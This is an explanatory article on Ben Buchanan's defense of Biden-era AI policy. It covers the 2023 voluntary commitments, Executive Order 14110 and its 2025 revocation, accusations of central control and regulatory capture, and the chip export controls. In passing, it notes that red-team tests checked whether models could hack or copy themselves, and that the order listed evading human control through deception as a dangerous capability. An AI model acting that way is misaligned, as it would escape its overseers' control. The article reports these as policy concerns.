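# Ben Buchanan's defense of the Biden administration's AI policy and the 2025 repeal

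## What were the Biden AI policies, and what was revoked in January 2025?

Ben Buchanan is a scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence who worked in the Biden White House from 2021 to January 2025 and became special adviser for AI in mid-2023. In those years the administration obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies, issued a long executive order on AI, restricted sales of advanced chips to China and wrote a directive on how defense and intelligence agencies should use AI. President Trump revoked the executive order on the day he took office, January 20, 2025. Republicans, venture capitalists and chip companies had attacked parts of the program, and Buchanan has continued to defend it publicly since he left.

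### Buchanan's part in the policies

Before joining the government, Buchanan taught at Georgetown University and was a senior fellow at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to his host at the CSIS think-tank event *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (2024). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and by then a White House official, hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to government documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which may keep paying them. Buchanan was Director for Technology and National Security on the National Security Council, then special adviser from June 2023 until January 2025, the dates given in Legaltech News' *The Race for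 AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has written three books on AI, cybersecurity and national security.

It is less clear how much of the policy was Buchanan's, because his short biographies differ. *Ben Buchanan*, from his publisher, Penguin Random House, says he "led the development and execution of AI policy" with the National Security Council. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* describes him as "responsible for coordinating" the administration's actions on AI, while the center's announcement of a talk, *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, describes him as helping to coordinate them.

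The weaker versions fit Buchanan's account better. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he presents the chip export controls as the work of a small group that included Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. He says the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, weighed their case against other concerns. He says "we worked on" the National Security Memorandum on AI, the October 2024 directive to defense and intelligence agencies. He claims more control over his later job on the domestic side of the White House, where he made hiring AI staff across the agencies a priority. He says he gets "no credit" for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States, and credits Chhabra and Khan instead.

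### The voluntary commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met with the heads of leading AI companies at the White House to discuss what the companies might promise to do. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced commitments on July 21, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more in September, bringing the total to 15.

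The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The most concrete is red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The companies agreed to do this before major releases, both themselves and with outside experts, and to check, among other things, whether a model could hack, copy itself or help with biological weapons. They also agreed to guard unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, on research into societal risks and on using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, are too general to check.

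The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released. This exempted every model on the market in July 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the document named. The government also got no special right to see the test results. When the Washington AI Network (2024) asked Buchanan whether companies sent him their reports first, he said no and explained that these were commitments to the public as well as to the president.

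In the July document, the administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers workers, civil rights, privacy, immigration and much else, but the part that imposed duties directly on AI developers is short. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups:

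- companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model"
- anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are automating powerful cyberattacks, evading human control through deception, and substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model meets this definition even if its developer adds safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities.

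A definition like this is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order set thresholds to use until Commerce set its own. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, connected by fast links, and the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

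Model developers had to tell the government what training they were doing and planning, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Section 4.2 did not require a license or approval before release, and it did not limit the size of models. Buchanan was accurate when he told the Washington AI Network, "It doesn't limit what they can develop", but some of his accompanying remarks went further than the text. He said that the order held companies accountable for doing the safety tests and that they had to hand over the results before release. The section required companies to report test results, but it did not plainly order anyone to run a test. Until the government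 had published its testing guidance, the duty covered only testing "that the company has conducted". The section also set no deadline tied to release, and instead required companies to provide the information "on an ongoing basis".

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Commerce explained its reasoning when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The act lets the president demand information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The department argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore has to know how many companies are building such models, whether the models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal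 or disable them. It also has to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use similar models to make weapons, so the industrial survey also covered the results of biological and cyber tests. This last argument has the weakest connection to factories and supplies, and critics objected, among other things, to the use of a wartime power.

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The proposed rule would have replaced it with quarterly notices covering plans for the following six months. After giving notice, a company would have had 30 days to answer detailed questions. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

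The order covered many of the same subjects as the July commitments, but it applied to every company above the threshold, not only to those that had signed. These companies reported to Commerce in confidence, while signers of the commitments reported to the public. Section 4.2 omitted many of the July measures, such as publishing reports on a model's limits and rewarding people who find flaws.

Most of the order's length went to tasks for the government itself. A selection:

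| Responsible body | Task | Deadline from October 30, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| State and Homeland Security | Speed up visas for AI specialists | 90 days |
| Regulators of critical infrastructure | Assess AI risks in their sectors | 90 days, then yearly |
| Treasury | Publish a report on AI-related cyber risks to financial institutions | 150 days |
| Defense and Homeland Security | Run pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software | 180 days |
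| White House science office | Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write guidelines for secure development and red-teaming | 270 days |
| Energy | Plan tools to test whether models can help create nuclear, biological and chemical threats | 270 days |
| Commerce | Consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download | 270 days |
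| White House national security and policy staff | Submit a draft National Security Memorandum on AI | 270 days |

The AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, took up the work on testing standards. Most of these tasks produced studies and guidance, though a few were steps toward binding rules. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who followed the screening framework. Officials were to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. Homeland Security had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. The order itself did not limit what companies could develop, but the work it started might have led to such limits.

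### How large is 10^26 operations?

Take a chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the class of the leading AI chips of 2023. In practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The sum is then:

- useful work per chip: 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 operations a second
- total chip time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years on a single chip

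A company would need about 32,000 such chips running continuously to finish in three months. A startup or university laboratory could not get nearly that many without a very rich backer.

By the same arithmetic, the cluster threshold was oddly high compared with the model threshold. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach 10^20. A developer with 32,000 chips could cross the model threshold in about three months on a cluster it had no separate duty to report.

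No public model of 2023 appears to have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25, or half. Both estimates are rough because neither developer published enough detail for a direct count, but the GPT-4 estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly five for the model to have reached the threshold. Commerce wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data above the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

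The reporting duty covered planned and ongoing training, so a company preparing a run above the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 had to report it long before the public heard of the model. But according to Epoch AI's figures, the order was revoked before any model known to have crossed the threshold was released. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The order would have covered all of them unless the Commerce Department raised the threshold, which it had the power to do.

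### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He later put the total number of revoked presidential orders and memoranda at 78, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The reasons given at the start of Executive Order 14148 concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation. It mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of the order it revoked.

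Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, gave the reasons specific to AI (Federal Register, 2025). It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its opening section says "this order revokes" certain existing AI policies that it describes as barriers to innovation, but the later sections don't revoke any. They refer to 14110 as already revoked, give three White House officials 180 days to write an action plan with other agencies, and order a review of what agencies had done under 14110. Neither this order nor the one that revoked 14110 identifies a particular duty in 14110 that had held a company back.

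That review was needed because revoking an executive order does not undo work already finished under it. An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch, and once a president withdraws it, officials no longer have to carry it out. But published guidelines stay published, signed contracts remain binding, and regulations issued under a statute stand until the agency changes them through the usual procedure. Both January orders were drafted with this in mind. Under 14148, the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to review everything done under the 78 listed documents and rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". Under 14179, agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, so far as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The White House budget office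 had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which were still in force.

The repeal had a more immediate effect on the reporting duty. Commerce was no longer instructed to collect reports from AI developers, and its permanent rule had been published only as a proposal, so it was not binding. Commerce kept the answers to the 2024 survey and the power to conduct such surveys, because the Defense Production Act is a statute and the order that delegated the president's survey authority to Commerce, Executive Order 13603 of 2012, is not on the list of 78. A later administration could send out a similar survey without new authority from Congress, as long as the act remained in force.

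Other parts of the Biden program had never depended on Order 14110. The chip export controls dated from October 2022, a year before the order, and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was based on export-control law. Order 14110 had called for the National Security Memorandum, but the memorandum was a separate presidential document, and Order 14148 directed the national security adviser to review it along with all other Biden national security memorandums. The companies' voluntary commitments were not government acts, so Trump could not revoke them. The national emergency over foreign cyberattacks also remained in effect, though 14110 had used it as the basis for proposed rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Trump told Congress so in a letter of March 17, 2025, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

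## Did the Biden White House try to control AI and shut out new companies?

Executive Order 14110 required some AI developers to report on their models but did not restrict what they could build or release. Its harshest critics worried more about what officials had allegedly told them in private than about the order's text. Other critics said that the order slowed innovation, or that people with ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had too much influence over policy.

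### Central control

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms, endorsed Trump in a July 2024 podcast that Fortune covered. Andreessen said Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies. He said they had warned the White House that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. He said the White House replied, in what he called a verbatim account, that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and would do the same to any area of mathematics "leading in a bad direction".

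Andreessen went further after the election, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said "don't even start startups", because two or three companies would dominate AI and the government would control them. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, an opinion piece that finds him credible, quotes the exchange. In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the May 2024 meetings had been "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

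These versions don't quite match. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile commentary, quotes Horowitz complaining on the July podcast that White House staff "know that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to field big models. This was a reasonable forecast in 2024, when a training run above the order's threshold needed tens of thousands of chips. By November, Andreessen was describing officials who would not permit startups to succeed. Different officials may have said different things, but someone who funds startups for a living could also easily hear a forecast of their failure as a threat.

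Horowitz told a milder version of the story about mathematics in February 2026, in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He recalled arguing that anyone who restricts AI models is "outlawing math in some way". He said the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, Horowitz brought up mathematics himself, and the official claimed that the government had the power to restrict it but did not announce a plan to do so.

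Andreessen has also given different accounts of how much the meetings mattered to him. In July 2024 he called a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains "the final straw" and said it tipped him toward Trump. When Rogan later asked what one does after a meeting like the ones on AI, he answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" Both the tax proposal and the meetings could have moved him, but he gave the meetings more weight in the later account.

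These claims are hard to check against the officials' side. Horowitz said in the July podcast that the two men had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. Neither man attributed the disputed remarks to a specific official in these interviews, and no minutes or recording of the meetings appear to be public.

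Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed the account when Weiss put it to him. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration but had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI if they obeyed. Altman had a reason to deny it, since OpenAI would have been one of the protected few, and he and Andreessen attended different meetings. But he also criticized the White House, doubting that it was competent enough for such a scheme and calling it "not that effective" overall, though he praised Raimondo.

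Sullivan's later remarks fit poorly with a plan for a cartel. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a mid-2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had met the leaders of all the frontier labs, along with investors, academics and technologists who doubted the claims about AI. He listed the concentration of wealth and power among AI's economic dangers, and said the technology was too uncertain for the government to be "too dictating". He had left office by then, and he did not discuss the May 2024 meetings in the interview.

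The evidence is better for a smaller complaint, that big companies had easier access. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Nvidia Discuss AI Infrastructure Needs With Biden Team* (2024) names technology executives from six companies at a White House meeting that September: OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The meeting was about power and data centers for very large AI projects, which partly explains the guest list. Still, a founder outside that group could fairly have felt that the White House had already decided which companies mattered.

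In a conversation at CSIS on December 9, 2024, about two weeks after the Rogan interview, Buchanan gave an account of the policy that contradicts the claim that the government controlled AI, though he did not mention Andreessen. "We have very little control over what companies put out in the United States," he said, and he called the private sector's lead "a wonderful thing". He said the Defense Department had been able to shape earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar because it paid for them, but it was not paying for frontier AI. That difference weakens the comparison with the 1940s that the unnamed official reportedly made.

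His account does not address the rest of the charge, including what anyone said in May 2024, whether his colleagues expected only two or three companies to survive, and whether they had talked about classifying research. It also does not show what a second Biden term would have brought.

The nuclear precedent is real, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. No such statute covers AI, and ordinary classification applies only to information that the government produces, owns or controls, so an administration would probably have needed a new law from Congress to classify a private company's mathematics.

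Some official probably did compare AI with nuclear physics, since Andreessen and Horowitz have both said so, 19 months apart. The evidence that the administration adopted such a plan is much weaker, and some of its actions conflicted with one. In July 2024, two months after the disputed meetings, the Commerce Department finished the study of downloadable models that the order had requested, and recommended against restricting them for the time being. Many startups build on such models, so a White House that wanted two or three controlled companies would have had good reason to restrict them. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, also became a leading AI developer while Biden was president, although few founders have as much money as Musk.

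### Burden on innovation

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, claiming it "hinders AI innovation and imposes radical ideas on the development of this technology". The platform instead promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Andreessen and Horowitz read this passage aloud with approval on their podcast and said they had discussed it with Trump over dinner.

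Horowitz thought regulators should wait until AI did something that needed regulating. He compared the administration to a government that outlaws cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and can't be controlled. In March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired a House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", where Republicans objected to the use of the Defense Production Act without new legislation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected that the administration's policy served an "anti-competitive agenda" of large technology companies. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader* describes a more practical complaint from smaller companies, that early-stage firms lack the staff and money to work through complex rules.

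Buchanan argued at CSIS that "you can go faster when you go safer". He said early railroads had many accidents until the companies and the government worked out safety standards. After that, trains also ran faster. He said aviation had developed similarly. He called the administration's approach a "light touch" with "no AI regulation", and described the AI Safety Institute as a voluntary service for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both chosen to let it test models before release. Buchanan said that engineers at the companies welcomed this because the government had experts in subjects they knew little about, such as biology. He also argued that shared technical standards would spare companies from facing 50 sets of rules in the United States and 193 around the world.

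The railroad example is weaker support for light regulation than Buchanan suggested. American railroads adopted air brakes and automatic couplers across the industry after Congress required them in 1893, and aircraft have needed federal certification since the 1920s. These cases suggest that safety rules can be good for a technology, but they don't show that voluntary standards would have been enough, because the rules were compulsory. "No AI regulation" was also an overstatement, since the order imposed a reporting requirement.

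That duty was cheap for the companies it covered. Commerce estimated about 330 hours of work a year per company under its proposed rule, or roughly eight weeks for one employee. The cost can be set against that of a model at the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, using the same chip as before and some round prices:

- reporting: 330 hours × $200 an hour = $66,000
- training: 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time ≈ 70 million hours, × $2 an hour = $140 million

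For a company that trained one such model a year, reporting would have added about 0.05% to the cost of the chips. Commerce may have underestimated the hours required, but even ten times as many would have added about 0.5%. A startup that trained smaller models, or built products on another company's, did not have to report on its models.

The order could, however, reach small developers in biology. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, so the same calculation gives only $140,000 of chip time. Many startups and some university laboratories could afford that, but $66,000 of paperwork would have been a real expense for them. The order did not stop EvolutionaryScale, a startup that designs proteins with AI, from launching its model ESM3 in June 2024, after training it with about 10^24 operations.

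There seems to be no documented case of the order blocking a product. Large companies were still investing heavily. Buchanan's host at CSIS said Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned to spend $300 billion on AI data centers and energy in 2025. That figure doesn't rule out that some founder gave up on an idea, or some investor declined to fund one, for fear of what Washington might do next. Such losses would leave little trace, so the critics have little evidence for their claim, but it is also hard to refute.

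The critics had a better argument about the future. Chips get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. Epoch AI's projections suggest that, at the original threshold, the reporting duty would have applied well beyond the richest laboratories by 2030. Companies also had some reason to see the reports as a first step, since the White House had said from the start that it wanted binding obligations.

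Altman's complaint was nearly the opposite of the platform's. He thought the administration should have prioritized building huge amounts of AI infrastructure and a supply chain in the United States. Buchanan agreed that electricity was the bottleneck. He told CSIS that companies had noticed faster federal permits since the September meeting, and that the White House had achieved this without lowering environmental or labor standards.

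### Capture by interested parties

Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Cruz made this accusation in a series of 2024 letters to federal agencies, which the Washington Examiner quotes in its April 2026 article on Buchanan's hiring. He objected to the use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in AI specialists from outside organizations. He cited "reasonable concerns" that these specialists were shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders, and named one of them, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

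Moskovitz has financial ties to both Anthropic and CSET, the Georgetown center where Buchanan worked. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Buchanan entered the White House. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

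According to documents the Examiner obtained, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked for the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. So taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his time. This makes his case weaker evidence for Cruz's complaint than the case of a fellow whose home institution bears the cost.

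Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had taken his orders only from Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His statement did not address the subtler worry that a rich donor can decide which experts have a career in AI policy, and therefore whom a president finds when he looks for advisers.

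The Examiner doesn't describe a message from Moskovitz or Anthropic asking for a particular rule, a grant that depended on one, or anything similar. The critics would need evidence of that kind to show that the funders directed policy. The Examiner also acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, which would explain the ties even if nobody gave instructions.

Buchanan's own record supports that explanation. The Examiner links the restriction of chip sales to China with Anthropic's interests. But Buchanan had argued in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article that computing power was important, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have taken the idea from the company. The article doesn't address the worry about donors choosing experts, though, because CSET already relied on Open Philanthropy's money by then.

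In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic itself was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for state AI laws that he said were damaging startups. Quartz reported both accusations in *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Semafor's technology editor disagreed, writing that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" when they talk about danger. Even if they are sincere, the company could still be seeking rules that suit it, because people can sincerely believe in a policy that also makes them money.

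Sacks returned to the subject in March 2026, days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in a dispute over military use. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring group, he endorsed Andreessen's story about the Biden officials as true and pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks had not worked in the Biden White House, so his endorsement is not a new firsthand account.

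He was right about the jobs. The Daily Beast reports that Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the chip controls, and Elizabeth Kelly, and that Buchanan advises the company. Kelly's move raises the most obvious concern because she directed the AI Safety Institute while it was arranging to test Anthropic's models. Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it, even without an offer. But Anthropic got no exemption from the order, and OpenAI had the same kind of testing agreement. An administration's political staff also all need new jobs at once after it loses an election, and people with these skills tend to find work at AI companies.

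If job moves and access proved capture, the charge would also apply to Sacks's own side. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides now regularly call Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government when considering moves that affect AI companies. Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. His firm had backed Trump to prevent restrictions on the release of frontier models, but Trump officials have since restricted some releases.

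Buchanan's advisory role is more reason for caution about what he has said since January 2025 than about what he did before then. Anthropic, which he advises, urged the Trump administration to keep strict limits on chip exports, so when he defends those limits today, he is defending a policy the company also wants.

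## Were the chip export rules a mistake?

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China from October 2022, and most of those controls are still in force. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 extended licensing requirements to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later. Buchanan defends both policies with the same argument about computing power, but that argument supports the China controls much better than the diffusion rule.

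### The argument about compute

Buchanan published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, before he joined the government. Majalla's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* reprints the article in full. He wrote that AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and that policymakers were neglecting computing power.

Buchanan started from the observation that models improve when developers train them with more compute. He cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 calculations. In his ChinaTalk interview, he says the strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as compute grows. Dario Amodei and his team wrote it before they founded Anthropic, so critics who see Anthropic's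 interests behind the controls can at least point to the paper's influence on Buchanan's thinking.

Buchanan also noted that the leading chip factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84% of its chips. He concluded that Washington and its allies could slow Chinese AI by withholding chips or the machines that make them.

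Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the export policy is that "it buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He doesn't claim that the policy would win the competition. In a later essay for Foreign Affairs, he and Tantum Collins called for a wider bargain between government and industry.

Buchanan also calls the chip controls "a robustly good action" that people can support without expecting human-level AI. The same chips can help design nuclear weapons and break codes, and officials gave those reasons for the controls in 2022.

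In the 2020 article, Buchanan had already raised what became the main objection to the rules, that cutting China off "could simply help China build its industry in the long run". He therefore thought limits on equipment might be the most promising approach, because China would be less able to develop the machines on its own.

### The controls on China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to send China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, feared that China would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the later diffusion rule, recounts this history.

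The 2022 limit on chips had a flaw because it required a license only for chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia legally sold China the A800 and H800, which were as powerful as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed and relied on two other measures:

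- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was 4,800.
- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 counted as advanced if its density was 5.92 or more, so a manufacturer couldn't escape the rule by dividing a large chip into several small ones.

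The 2023 rule closed the H800 loophole and extended the controls to more countries and to overseas companies with Chinese parents. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400 in the same rule. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

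### The AI diffusion rule

Until January 2025, the rules mostly targeted China and other countries that worried the US government. The diffusion rule required a license for advanced chips everywhere, with exemptions based on where buyers were from. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy freely if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Every other country got a limited supply.

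The bureau wrote the limits in TPP, which divides into H100s as follows:

| Buyer outside the 18 partners and the embargoed countries | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, without a license | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government signs a security agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
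| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Purchases by approved companies, which had to meet strict security standards, did not count against the country's limit. Neither did the small orders in the first row or chips sent abroad for manufacturing or storage. Large American cloud companies could get a broader approval to build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the partner group. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

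Gregory Allen, who directs the AI center at CSIS, compared the country limit with Elon Musk's data center in Tennessee, which had about 100,000 H100s. A country's ordinary buyers could acquire 50,000 chips over three years, half as many as that one data center had. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips could still perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, in about 58 days. The bureau intended to let these countries build models somewhat behind the frontier, and it set the approved companies' limits about one generation behind.

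The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also presented the rule as relief for small buyers. Allen agreed on that point in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), saying governments had complained of long waits for a license to buy as few as 12 chips.

Buchanan's claim that the policy doesn't depend on a belief in human-level AI is harder to accept for this rule. Nuclear simulations are a reason to keep chips from the Chinese military, but they hardly explain a three-year limit on chip exports to Poland or Switzerland. Allen linked the rule to a belief among leading developers that transformative AI was only a few years away, and called the rule a "break glass in case of emergency tool". Someone who expected slower progress could reasonably support the 2022 controls but oppose this rule.

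### Objections to the rules

The day the diffusion rule came out, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Oracle's Ken Glueck predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to China, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*. That figure is hard to believe, because the United States and its 18 partners include most of the largest buyers. Microsoft said at first that it could comply, but by February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, was warning that the rule would help China spread its own AI technology, as China had done with 5G telecoms.

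The diplomatic complaint was stronger. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*, lists Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the partners facing limits. Officials told Allen that countries in the top group needed a record of stopping smuggling as well as friendship with Washington. That may explain Israel's exclusion, since Allen said smuggling had been a problem there, but Poland, a NATO ally, could fairly object to ranking below neutral Ireland.

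Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that seven Republican senators urged Commerce in April 2025 to withdraw the rule, arguing that buyers would otherwise turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Commerce agreed on May 13, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

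The withdrawal was incomplete. Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but it withdrew a draft from White House review in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations that May, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the GAO treated the order not to enforce the rule as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress.

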